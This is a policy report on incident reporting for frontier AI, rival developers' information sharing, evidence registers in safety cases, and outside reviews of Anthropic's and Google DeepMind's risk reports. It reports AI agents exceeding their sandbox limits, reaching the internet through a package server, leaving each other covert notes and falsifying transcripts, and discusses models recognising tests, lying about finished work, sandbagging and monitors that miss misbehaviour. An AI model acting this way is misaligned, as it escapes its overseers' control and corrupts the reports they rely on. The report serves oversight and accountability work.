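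| Threshold | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of the model; harm from a catastrophic risk; or deception of the developer that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | Close to California's | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breach of fundamental rights law | White House: "incidents", undefined. Guidance: significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls |
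| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | "Immediately" |
| Near misses | No, though the deception test requires no actual harm | As in California | Only as background to a serious incident | Yes, in the guidance |
| Internal testing | Yes, except deception that a test was meant to provoke | As in California | Unclear for models not yet on the market | Yes, this is the guidance's main subject |
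| Reports by outsiders | The public can report to the state | As in California | Developers should tell users and others how to report | The guidance advises developers to open a channel for affected parties |

All four regimes put the main duty on the developer. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes a wider purpose, which is to let users, victims and anyone else who knows of an incident inform the institutions responsible. The state laws partly serve this purpose by accepting reports from the public. But a member of the public would find it hard to show that an event met California's threshold, since that can depend on what the model did inside the developer's systems.

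The federal guidance has the broadest definition, covering any "control incident" in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that bypass its operator's limits, whether or not anyone outside is affected. A near miss is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. The definition excludes actions caused mainly by an attacker, such as one who hides instructions in a web page the agent reads. Hoefer reports that the White House's own process will also cover jailbreaks and hacks, so a developer may eventually have to sort each event by cause before it knows where to report it.

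### The Hugging Face intrusion under each rule

Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California officials said the intrusion did not meet the state's threshold.

The text of the law explains the result. OpenAI had lost control of the agents, but nobody died or suffered a physical injury. The damage was far below the law's definition of a catastrophe, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The remaining ground for reporting is deception. Some agents falsified their transcripts, and one can argue that ExploitGym, a test of hacking, was not meant to provoke this. But the deception must also demonstrate a materially greater catastrophic risk, which is a matter of judgement. METR did not learn that some of the falsification had succeeded until its last visit to OpenAI in August,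 so the strongest evidence for reporting the incident did not exist when the public first heard of it.

OpenAI notified the EU authorities. The code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, and gives cyberattacks as an example. If this incident counts as one, OpenAI had until 25 July, because it realised on 20 July that its agents were responsible. Some doubt remains about whether the duty covers an unreleased research model, and whether the copied files amount to serious harm to property. OpenAI avoided having to settle either point by notifying anyway.

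New York's law would probably have given the same result as California's, because it uses nearly the same definition. The federal guidance did not yet exist, but the intrusion fits its definition of a control incident exactly. The forbidden internet access that an OpenAI team noticed in late May, more than six weeks before the intrusion, arguably fits it too. A report then might have led someone to ask how the agents were getting out. The guidance could not have guaranteed a report, though, because it is voluntary and the team would have had to recognise what it had seen.

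After the intrusion, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Governor Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, calls the gap a mistake. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the law will also influence rules elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

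### GovAI's seven recommendations

In September 2026, GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* proposed changes to the state and European rules. It starts by observing that the public learned of recent incidents through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, their victims and government testers, rather than through mandatory reports.

Its first two recommendations would widen the duty to cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The third would require independent investigations of sufficiently serious events. After the July intrusion, an investigator with a legal mandate could have asked the questions that OpenAI's agreement with METR ruled out.

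GovAI also wants agents to be easier to trace to their developers. For instance, a developer could add an identifier and a contact address to every web request its test agents send, so that a police force that received a strange tip could look up its source. This would have worked well for the visa forms, since that model was not hiding. But an agent that has broken out of its environment, as OpenAI's did, may send traffic by a route that adds no identifier.

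GovAI's fifth recommendation is that the rules specify what data developers must preserve, since the usual retention period of 30 days can be too short. Its sixth is to try out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. Finally, it recommends that developers be required to plan repairs, that somebody check the repairs were made, and that the whole industry learn the lessons. The EU's rules currently require neither an outside investigation nor the routine sharing of lessons.

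Together, these changes would have helped most with the gap between OpenAI and Hugging Face. They would help less with untested claims or unnoticed events.

### Arguments against wider duties

Critics can object that near misses are too numerous to report. When Anthropic searched its old transcripts, a first pass flagged 9.2 million. If one in a thousand of those had contained a near miss, the company would have had 9,200 reports to file from one search. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a reporting mechanism can be too broad to act on or too narrow for meaningful oversight. An official who receives thousands of reports about agents that retried a blocked download may overlook the one about an agent that got around the block.

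Experience in aviation suggests that a large volume of reports is manageable if somebody pays for analysts. NASA runs a confidential system that receives roughly 100,000 reports a year from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. AI developers could also reduce the volume by sending individual reports only when an agent got past a real control, and counts by type for everything else. Regulators would then have to avoid ranking companies by those counts, since that would penalise careful monitoring.

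Self-incrimination is a more serious difficulty. Hoefer notes that a candid report may set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which is what a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. A company that expects a lawsuit will have its lawyers write the report, and they may leave out the useful details.

NASA's aviation reporting system protects people who report by removing their names. The aviation regulator also agrees not to use the reports for punishment, except where they concern accidents or crimes. Removing names would not work as well for AI, because few companies build the most advanced models and the details of an incident often identify which one was involved. The protection would have to come from law. That law should probably protect only the report itself and leave victims free to sue using evidence from elsewhere, since otherwise a company could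 file a quick report to escape liability for negligence.

The last objection is that reporting could create security risks. A government file of working attacks on AI models would be worth stealing, and a rushed report might describe a weakness before anyone had fixed it. These risks are a good reason to leave the working attack out of the first report, but not to leave out the incident. A regulator would have learned a great deal in May from the sentence "Our test agents reached the internet through the package server", and an outsider couldn't have used it to break in.

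These objections support a graded duty, with brief early reports and details later, more than they support the high thresholds in the state laws. But these objections do not address a weakness that even a wider duty would have, which is that deadlines that run from discovery do not start until the developer looks. Under California's 15-day deadline, for example, an early-October report of the July police tip would have been on time, and a developer that never searched its transcripts would never be late. A reporting duty therefore has to come with a duty to monitor, or it gives companies a reason to look for incidents less.

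### Sharing between rival developers

Reports to a government do not necessarily reach other developers, whose systems may have the same flaw. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) treats information sharing and incident reporting as separate tools with different purposes. Companies share information to defend themselves, which requires speed and technical detail, whereas an authority that oversees them needs a reliable account of what happened.

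The Forum's members, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have signed an agreement to share information about flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security, threats involving unauthorised access to models or manipulation of them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The agreement applies only to risks to national security and public safety, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks. The institute could not establish how companies implement the agreement or how much they use it.

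A jailbreak that extracts instructions for a weapon clearly falls within these terms. It is less clear how a company would classify the discovery that its agents had left each other notes on a package server, or that a model had filed a visa application because a practice form would not load. Other developers would benefit from hearing about both incidents, since their test environments may have similar faults.

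In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, with some outer safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, while o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, behaved as well as or better than Claude. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more questions but made more mistakes.

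Rivals make useful testers because they have the skills, know from their own models which failures to look for, and have a commercial reason to find faults. A clean result from a rival should therefore reassure readers more than one from a firm that hopes for repeat business. But when two companies test each other, each knows that the other can retaliate, which may make both less critical. The exercise also covered models that customers were already using, so neither company could use the other's results to decide whether to release them. Each company knew its own models better than the other's, so the comparisons were rough.

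Commercial relations between OpenAI and Anthropic were difficult even then. That August, *Wired* reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, though Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests.

Competition law also complicates sharing. In the United States and the EU, it restricts agreements between competitors and can apply when they exchange commercially sensitive information. US authorities stated in 2014 that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats carried little antitrust risk, because such information reveals little about companies' prices or plans. A message that a certain prompt defeats a certain kind of filter seems similar. An agreement that nobody will release a model until everyone has repaired the filter is much riskier, because it limits what the companies offer their customers.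 Details such as how a developer trained a model or when it plans to release the next one fall between these two cases. They may be necessary to explain a failure, but company lawyers may well advise against sending them.

Cotra writes that private sharing of evidence between AI companies has "been tried and it's very difficult in practice". She blames social and legal obstacles, and says that competitors mainly learn about each other's work from publications. Researchers at AI companies tell her that they read rivals' papers, system cards and risk reports, but that these rarely contain enough detail to be as helpful as they could be. She doesn't describe the failed attempts, so it's hard to judge whether a better-designed arrangement would succeed.

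Anthropic searched its own transcripts after OpenAI's public disclosure, which supports her view that publication works. A rival can act on a public disclosure without a legal agreement, and victims, regulators and independent researchers can read it too.

Publication is a poor way to share a working jailbreak, however, because criminals can read it too, so developers still need a private channel for attacks that somebody could use before a repair is ready. They have much less reason to keep quiet about how their own agents misbehaved, especially once they have closed the route the agents used. A developer that reads about agents using a package server to leave each other messages can immediately check its own servers for the same behavior.

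## Entering outside findings in the safety case and acting on them

An outside finding can reach a developer and still have no effect on its safety case. Even a discovery by the developer's own staff can get lost, as OpenAI's early sightings of the agents' message board did. A developer can prevent this by keeping an evidence register, a dated list of the findings it has considered in its safety case, with each finding's source, status and effect on the argument.

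A register works only if the safety case contains claims that a finding could contradict. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes outside evaluations as additional evidence for claims about what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. But Cotra points out that AI companies don't usually make structured claims about risk that somebody could cleanly verify or refute. Such a company has to write its claims down first. Otherwise its staff could file every report without noticing that one contradicts a claim the company relies on.

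### What to record

Each entry needs the dates when the tester saw the problem, when the report arrived and when somebody entered it. A long gap between arrival and entry means reports are going unread.

The entry should name the tester and whoever paid for the work. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal. There were few outside evaluators, the same ones worked for several developers, and some received money from developers whose models they helped to evaluate. Naming the tester lets readers check whether several clean results came from unconnected testers, which is more reassuring than the same number from one firm.

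Staff also need to record the exact version of the model and which safeguards were on. According to *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), outside evaluators have mostly tested models with the safeguards in place. In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao proposes attaching each safety result to a cryptographic hash of the model, a short code computed from the model's file that changes if the file does. Nobody could then reuse a result for a different version unnoticed. A tester who reaches the model over the internet can't compute the hash, so the developer would have to supply it.

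The number of attempts a model gets also affects its score. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* reports that Google DeepMind first published a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, then about 0.72 when it allowed the model several attempts. If a tester reports only that the model's ability was "low", the developer needs to find out how many attempts the tester allowed.

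The entry for an outside finding should have separate fields for how sure the developer is that the event happened as described and how much it would matter if it did. An anonymous, blurry screenshot of a model explaining how to make a nerve agent would score low on the first and very high on the second. Averaging the two into "medium" would hide the severity that makes the report worth investigating.

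### From a finding to a defeater

Somebody then has to restate the finding as a defeater, which is a reason to doubt a particular claim. Engineers often do this with the word "unless". *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small drone whose battery has enough charge to complete the flight, unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated. For an AI model, the claim might be that safeguards block requests for attack code, unless an attacker spreads the request over several sessions. Staff can also see what to test from a defeater written this way.

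In their 2025 paper on confidence, Barrett and colleagues explain how the outcome of the investigation affects the claim. If staff confirm a defeater that directly contradicts the claim, the claim is false. If they confirm one that only casts doubt on it, the claim becomes unsupported. It also stays unsupported if they can't confirm or rule out the defeater. Any claim that depends on an unsupported claim is unsupported too, up to and including the main claim that the model is safe enough.

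If the developer can neither refute a defeater nor remove its cause, it has to accept the doubt as a remaining risk or withdraw the claim. Acceptance is the easiest option to abuse because it requires no new evidence. Barrett and colleagues' method calls for an explicit assessment of how severe and how likely the harm could be, though they acknowledge that this may be impossible for attacks nobody has thought of. A developer might rely on monitoring to catch such attacks, but if it doubts the monitoring, it cannot estimate what the monitoring would miss. Each acceptance should therefore name the person responsible, give a reason and have an expiry date.

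The team that wrote the safety case should not make these decisions alone, because it wants the case to succeed. Barrett and colleagues compare such a team to a defence lawyer, who can be one-sided without doing harm as long as somebody argues the other side. They recommend appointing challengers from elsewhere in the company before turning to outsiders.

A developer with many open defeaters also has to decide which to investigate first. Barrett and colleagues start with those that threaten the logic of the argument, then those that would force the largest changes. They rank the rest by a score, which with equal weights is

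$$\frac{\text{probability that the defeater is right} + \text{effect on confidence}}{\text{effort to resolve it}}$$

The effect on confidence is how much confidence in the main claim would rise if the defeater proved wrong. Adding it to the probability that the defeater is right seems a mistake. Take two defeaters that each need an effort of 0.5. One is 90% likely to be right but has an effect of 0.01, and scores 1.82. The other is 20% likely to be right and has an effect of 0.4, and scores 1.2. The developer would investigate the one with almost no effect first. Multiplying probability by effect would reverse the order.

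The probabilities are also hard to obtain. Barrett and colleagues had 50 copies of a small language model estimate, over several rounds, how likely various defeaters were to be right. The estimate for "Serious attacks may stay undisclosed" was 69% and varied little when they repeated the exercise. But copies of one model share blind spots, so their agreement is weak evidence that the figure is accurate.

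### Checklists

A register contains only the doubts someone has raised, but checklists can prompt people to raise others. The checklist by Barrett and colleagues covers faulty reasoning, uncertainty about the future, uncertainty about completeness and cognitive biases. Under confirmation bias, it includes the question of whether the developer has looked for evidence against its safety claim. Another question is whether the developer has included the judgements of lesser-known experts, which could help a student whose report would otherwise get low priority.

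Gohar and colleagues sorted defeaters from published safety arguments into seven classes: logical fallacies, changes of context, invalid evidence, faulty requirements, structural weaknesses, adversaries and uncertainty. Four types within these classes are especially relevant to outside findings. The AI examples in the table are invented.

| Type of defeater | Drone example from Gohar and colleagues | Example for an AI model |
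|---|---|---|
| Omission of key evidence | The wind is below the limit, but the argument leaves out gusts | The safety case cites a red team's clean result but not that the team had only two days |
| Ignoring counter-evidence | The drone passed its standard tests, but it has failed in real conditions | The safeguards passed the developer's tests, but a customer has broken them |
| Arguing from ignorance | The battery has never had a fault, so it is healthy | No customer has complained, so agents stay within their permissions |
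| Data drift | The wind changes and the pilot doesn't notice | Customers give their agents new tools after the tests |

The taxonomy draws on only six safety arguments from ten papers, all about physical systems such as drones. Gohar and colleagues also warn that people who follow fixed categories may overlook new kinds of defeater.

An author can also answer every item on a checklist and still produce a misleading case. In their 2026 paper on understanding, Barrett and colleagues call one version of this "pathological coherence", in which a case is consistent because its authors suppressed whatever didn't fit. They suggest asking whether the case's authors excluded awkward facts, whether they admitted a doubt in one chapter but disregarded it in the conclusion, and whether the argument works only because they drew the system's boundary too narrowly. A developer that relies on outsiders for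 evidence should also ask which outsiders it approached, and which of them refused or never replied.

### An invented register with five entries

Suppose a developer is preparing a safety case, dated 1 December, for version 2.1 of its model. The case claims that the safeguards stop a skilled attacker from getting working help with a break-in, that agents almost never exceed the permissions their customers give them, and that the model does not reveal one customer's data to another. Every outside finding entered so far concerns version 2.0.

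| Source and date | Safeguards | Finding | Defeater | Confidence | Status on 1 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute, 14 September | Not stated | A verdict of "fail" on help with break-ins, without scores or transcripts | The safeguards work, unless the institute got past them | Skilled tester, but the safeguards may have been off | Open. The developer has asked about the safeguards and requested a test of 2.1 |
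| Bank's red team, 2 October | On | Working attack code in 12 of 40 attempts, with transcripts | The safeguards work, unless an attacker spreads the request over several sessions | High. Staff repeated the attack and succeeded in 11 of 40 attempts | Confirmed. Claim withdrawn; only vetted customers may use either version for security work |
| Hospital group, 20 September | On | None. It declined to share its agents' logs, citing patients' privacy | Agents respect permissions, unless they exceeded them at the hospitals | Nothing to rate | Accepted as a remaining risk by the head of safety until 1 March, because these agents cannot change records |
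| Cloud platform, asked 5 September, reminded 5 October | On | None. It has not replied to a request for its count of confirmed violations | Agents respect permissions, unless they exceed them on this platform | Nothing to rate | Open. The claim now covers only customers who use the developer's own API |
| User of the developer's app, 11 October | On | A screenshot of the model giving a stranger's phone number | Customers' data is safe, unless the number came from another customer | Low at first | Answered. The log shows that the number came from a public web page |

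The hospital group and the cloud platform have entries even though neither sent any evidence. If the developer recorded only findings, a reader would see nothing about either and might assume nothing had gone wrong there. A reader could also challenge the reasons for accepting the hospital's refusal, since an agent that cannot change a record might still send it to the wrong person.

The bank's transcripts make the institute's verdict look more serious. On its own, the verdict could have come from a test with the safeguards off, so it wouldn't necessarily count against the safeguards claim. But the bank has shown that skilled attackers can get past the safeguards, so the institute may have done so too, perhaps by a method that the new restrictions won't stop. The developer should therefore keep asking about the verdict even though it has already withdrawn the claim.

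Whoever approves the release also has to decide what to do about a verdict she cannot examine. In their paper on understanding, Barrett and colleagues ask a decision-maker to list what she does not understand and say whether her decision depends on each item. She can leave the gaps that don't affect her decision, but for any that do, she has to resolve the gap, explain why she can trust somebody else's understanding, or not decide. She might reasonably trust the institute's competence and restrict the model on its word, but it would be much harder to justify trusting a colleague's guess that the safeguards had been off. Barrett and colleagues tried their method on two scenarios but have not yet tested whether it reveals what a real decision-maker understands.

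### Wording the completeness claim

This register supports a limited completeness claim. The table puts it next to a version that claims too much.

| | Wording the register supports | Overclaiming version |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | "This case considers every outside finding about versions 2.0 and 2.1 that we had received by 1 December." | "This case considers all relevant evidence about the model." |
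| Search | "We asked the four organisations that we knew had tested version 2.0 or used it on a large scale." | "We consulted widely with outside experts and customers." |
| Replies | "One sent transcripts, one sent only a verdict, one refused and one has not replied." | "Our partners shared valuable findings." |
| Result | "We have withdrawn the safeguards claim. We cannot explain the verdict, and we do not know how agents behaved at the hospital group or on the cloud platform." | "We addressed the issues they raised and know of no serious incidents." |

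An employee could write most of the overclaiming version without telling an outright lie. The developer did consult outsiders, the bank did share a valuable finding, and nobody has reported a serious incident. But readers will take "know of no serious incidents" as reassurance, even though the developer probably wouldn't have heard about an incident at the hospital group. "All relevant evidence" also leaves the standard unstated.

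The developer needs evidence even for the modest wording, because "every outside finding that we had received" is true only if reports reach the register. It could test this by asking colleagues to send, say, 60 realistic dummy reports to its support desk, security address and sales staff. If all 60 reached the register, the developer could be 95% confident that it was losing fewer than about 5% of similar reports.

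A company may hesitate to publish a safety case that admits gaps in its outside evidence, because rivals will publish safety cases that don't and look safer. Regulators and large customers could reduce this disadvantage by asking every developer which outside testers and deployers refused to share evidence and which never replied.

### How developers respond in public

Developers rarely document what they do about outside findings, according to *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a study by Casper, Singh, Kamachee and Raedler that Harvard's Belfer Center published in November 2026. They collected reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, then narrowed the findings down in stages.

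| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 |
| Distinct findings in those reports | 1,120 |
| Adverse empirical findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard | 211 |
| Of these, findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Of these, findings without a specific and proportionate company response on the public record | 154 (86%) |

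The researchers used the developers' own published safety frameworks to decide what might be a credible hazard, so companies can't easily object that the standard wasn't theirs. They also fixed the criteria for significant risk in advance. They counted a response if it was a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and if the company documented it publicly and explicitly attributed it to the finding. Only 25 of the 179 findings had such a response.

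The 86% does not show that companies did nothing about those findings. A developer may repair a flaw without announcing it, particularly if an announcement would help attackers, or announce the repair without crediting the tester. It may also investigate and conclude that the tester was wrong, which would be a good answer to a defeater but is not a mitigation. If developers quietly fixed half of the 154, they acted on 102 of the 179 findings, or 57%, and the study would still have produced the same 86%.

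The study also covers only published findings, and developers may respond better to what contracted testers tell them privately before a release. The 211 findings also could not include any about unnamed models, such as the results the UK's institute once published for four leading models without saying which was which.

The result is still serious for anyone who has to rely on a safety case. The safety case's author bears the burden of proof, and a reader cannot tell whether a problem was fixed without being reported or was neglected. Developers could fix much of this with little effort. A sentence such as "We changed the filter in version 2.1 after the bank's report" would meet the study's definition without describing the attack.

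The Belfer Center researchers found that policymakers had taken up only 40 of the 211 findings, with binding action in just one case. They recommend formal procedures for responding to findings, making repairs and following up, modelled on the oversight of industries such as food, drugs and transport.

### Findings about older versions

Developers replace their models every few months, so many findings concern a version that the current safety case does not cover. As with findings about early checkpoints, the developer should assume that an adverse finding still applies until somebody shows that it doesn't. If a test found no problem, the developer should confirm that result on the new version. Rerunning an old attack usually takes little effort.

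Exceptions are reasonable when little has changed. A template safety framework by METR (2025) has a section on "similarly safe or safer models", and a developer could use such a rule to carry over a result that found no problems. The developer would have to explain why none of the differences between the versions could affect the result. New tools or wider permissions might matter more than a small change to the model itself.

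Zhao suggests formal rules for carrying results forward, and notes that a change can alter the kind of claim a result supports. For example, a developer may be able to certify that a dataset contains no personal information. Once it has trained a model on the data, it needs to measure how well the model resists attempts to extract what it has memorised, and the result is a matter of degree. Zhao has tried the rules only in a prototype.

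To close a finding, the developer has to test the repair on unseen prompts, for the same reason that a tester might hold back half of its tasks. If the bank's original attack fails in all 100 attempts on version 2.1 but a reworded one succeeds in 7 of 100, the finding stays open.

If the developer fixed the problem by adding a filter outside the model, the finding is resolved only for uses with the filter on. The finding applies again whenever somebody switches the filter off for a test or for trusted staff, as Anthropic did for its contractors.

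Repairs are hardest to judge when the finding concerns dishonest behaviour. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes the question of whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment. Suppose a model lied about finishing its work and the developer trained it until testers saw no more lies. The model may have become honest, or it may have learned to lie only where testers won't notice. To judge which, the developer would need results from tests it did not use in training. If it has none, it should list the doubt as a remaining risk.

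A finding also stays open for the old version as long as anyone is using that version. Retired entries should remain in the register because the same weakness may return in a later model, and staff will recognise it sooner if they can look up the earlier fix.

### Reopening the case

The developer should decide before release which events will reopen a claim, because afterward the risk of losing customers will give it a reason not to reopen one. For the invented model, the list might look like this.

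| Event | What the developer reopens | First step |
|---|---|---|
| A credible report contradicts a claim | That claim and everything that depends on it | Try to reproduce the finding |
| Another developer discloses a failure that this model could share | Claims about the same behaviour or test set-up | Search its own logs for the same signs |
| A party that refused or never replied sends evidence | The claim its entry concerns | Compare the evidence with the reasons for accepting the risk |
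| The model gets new tools, or somebody turns a safeguard off | Claims tested without that change | Repeat the relevant tests |
| An accepted risk reaches its expiry date | The acceptance | Ask the outside party again |

Current safety frameworks are rarely this specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria from established risk management. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. The commitments were often too vague for a reader to predict what a company would do or check later whether it had kept them.

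A trigger also needs a deadline, which a developer may find hard to meet. Barrett and colleagues, in their paper on confidence, examine a promise to deal with a new kind of cyberattack within seven days, with one day to detect it, five to revise the safety case and one to take the model offline. They give the seven components of this argument hypothetical probabilities between 60% and 90%, which multiply to a 17% chance that the whole argument holds. One defeater they consider is that managers under pressure to keep the system running may ignore the shutdown procedure.

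A popular model could attract so many reports that its safety case would never be closed. Under a strict reading of the rules, one unresolved defeater leaves the main claim unsupported, so a malicious rival could keep a model off the market by sending in a new doubt every week. To avoid this, the developer can reject a report that gives it nothing to check. It can also accept a plausible doubt as a remaining risk for a week or two while staff investigate, provided that the possible harm in that time is small. If the harm could be catastrophic, it should restrict the model first.

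The person who keeps the register therefore needs the authority to suspend a claim without the consent of the team that sells the model. If OpenAI had had a rule that any unexplained contact between test agents reopens the containment claim, the decision on 27 June to let the test continue would not have been left to the on-call staff.

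## Having outsiders check whether the case leaves evidence out

A developer that publishes a completeness claim still asks readers to trust its register. Outsiders can test the claim by reading the company's files and questioning its staff, or by looking for holes in the argument using only published documents. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports with the company's help since 2025. Six reviewers examined Google DeepMind's safety case in 2026 with very little help from the company, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how much they were able to do.

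### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR began its first review in August 2025, when Anthropic sent it a draft of the pilot report on sabotage risk, the risk that a model acting on its own contributes to a later catastrophe. According to the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR then gave Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that it expected its conclusions to depend on, and asked the company to confirm or deny each one.

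Several assumptions concerned the model's written reasoning. If a developer penalises a model whenever it writes about deceiving people, the model may learn to leave such thoughts out, which would make its reasoning poor evidence of what it intends. Anthropic first answered that this training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible. It then revised parts of its report. Anthropic could have found this evidence without METR, but nobody had looked hard enough until METR asked.

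METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the official answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. METR noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is weak evidence. If one employee in ten knew something that contradicted the answers, METR would need to interview 29 employees at random to have a 95% chance of reaching one who did.

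METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It also recommended that Anthropic put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents and share them with reviewers, so that a claim to have found no concerning incidents would be more convincing. The break-in that Anthropic overlooked until August 2026 happened less than three months after METR published this advice.

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and again agreed that the risk was very low. It worried that the model might have recognised Anthropic's alignment tests as tests, and it pointed out some mild misbehaviour that those tests had missed. METR added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. This statement was accurate, because the January break-in by an early version of the same model happened during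 a test, before the release. But METR was drawing reassurance from an absence of incidents before anyone had searched Anthropic's records, which held the unread transcript of the break-in.

METR was more critical of the February risk report's section on automated research, which it reviewed in May. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low if it had seen only the report's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests supported it, as did the lack of any public report that the model had automated research in an important field.

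In its August 2026 Risk Report, which covered models as of 15 July, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

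Jurkovic and colleagues had read the internal version of the report, which contained examples of worrying behaviour and of how Anthropic's monitoring had responded. These examples, which the public version left out, made the monitoring look weaker than the public evidence did. They also raised the reviewers' estimate of the risk from two routes a model could take to sabotage safety research, according to the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. METR asked Anthropic to publish four of the withheld items.

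Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since describing what the monitoring misses would help someone evade it. But a reader of the public report would have overestimated the monitoring and had no way to correct the mistake. Anthropic could have kept the examples secret and still written that they lowered its confidence in the monitoring.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended S-1 securities filing (November 2026) that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current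 models. METR's review may have contributed, but the reasons given in the filing don't settle whether it did.

| Review | What METR saw | What the public could not see | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, pilot report on sabotage | The unredacted report, Anthropic's internal review of it, test data, and answers to written and spoken questions | Short technical passages, each marked in the text, and the answers to the checklist | Anthropic revised the report; METR's list of significant issues fell from six to three |
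| March 2026, sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report and other internal materials | Five passages of the report | Anthropic revised the report, and METR reviewed both versions |
| May 2026, automated research | Internal materials, some of them from an earlier review | Those materials | Anthropic planned changes, which METR covered in a second review |
| October 2026, misalignment | Only the internal version of the August report | Examples of worrying behaviour and of the monitoring's response | METR asked Anthropic to publish four items |
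| November 2026, automated research | A private version of the August report and extensive internal data | Most of the evidence METR found most informative about the pace of research | Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold |

METR accepted Anthropic's main conclusion all five times, so its reasons are much more informative than its verdicts. In October 2025 METR thought the report's evidence was mostly good enough. By May 2026 it was relying on evidence from outside the report, and in October it was relying on the models being too weak to do much damage, which will stop being true as models improve.

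### A review from published documents

The six people who reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case worked from the published case, the company's safety framework and the model's data sheet. The company clarified the main claim before they started and could comment on their draft.

Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down concerns, so that the group would not settle too early on one person's view. They then worked out for themselves the paths by which a model used inside Google could cause severe harm. Some paths led directly to harm, while in others a model or careless staff weakened Google's safety systems and a later model exploited the weakness. The reviewers compared these paths with the case's central assumption, that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both exceptional stealth and an awareness of its own situation. Two of them also went through the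 argument step by step, listing defeaters, and then checked each other's work.

Next, the reviewers judged how strongly the test results supported each claim. The results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not reliably stealthy on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak support to the claim that matters for safety, which is that the model lacks the stealth it would need in real use. The reviewers considered putting numbers on these judgements but decided the numbers would be too subjective.

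They also wrote three counter-cases, each a structured argument that part of the safety case fails.

| Counter-case | Main reasons |
|---|---|
| The tests cannot support the claim | DeepMind did not show that the model was trying its best. The tests of situational awareness were narrow, the stealth tests overlapped, and the model might have other tools in real use |
| Human oversight may not work | The case does not specify the oversight. AI systems work faster than employees, many copies can make the same mistake at once, and tired reviewers may trust what a model tells them |
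| Tests of the product are not enough | Aviation, nuclear power and medicine also require evidence about how a company develops its product and makes decisions |

Writing a counter-case helps reviewers find missing evidence because they have to ask what would make the system unsafe and then who would know. For example, a reviewer writing the counter-case about oversight would go to the people who watch the model at work, whom the safety case never quotes.

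Some of the reviewers' criticisms are hard to satisfy. It may be impossible to prove that a model is not deliberately underperforming, and if so, the first counter-case would defeat any argument from inability. The reviewers also had to supply their own definition of severe harm, which was a single incident with losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. One of their examples of severe harm without stealth, a faulty trading program that cost the firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012, falls well short of that definition. The CrowdStrike failure, which cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone, meets it, and one valid example is enough to refute a claim that such harm cannot happen.

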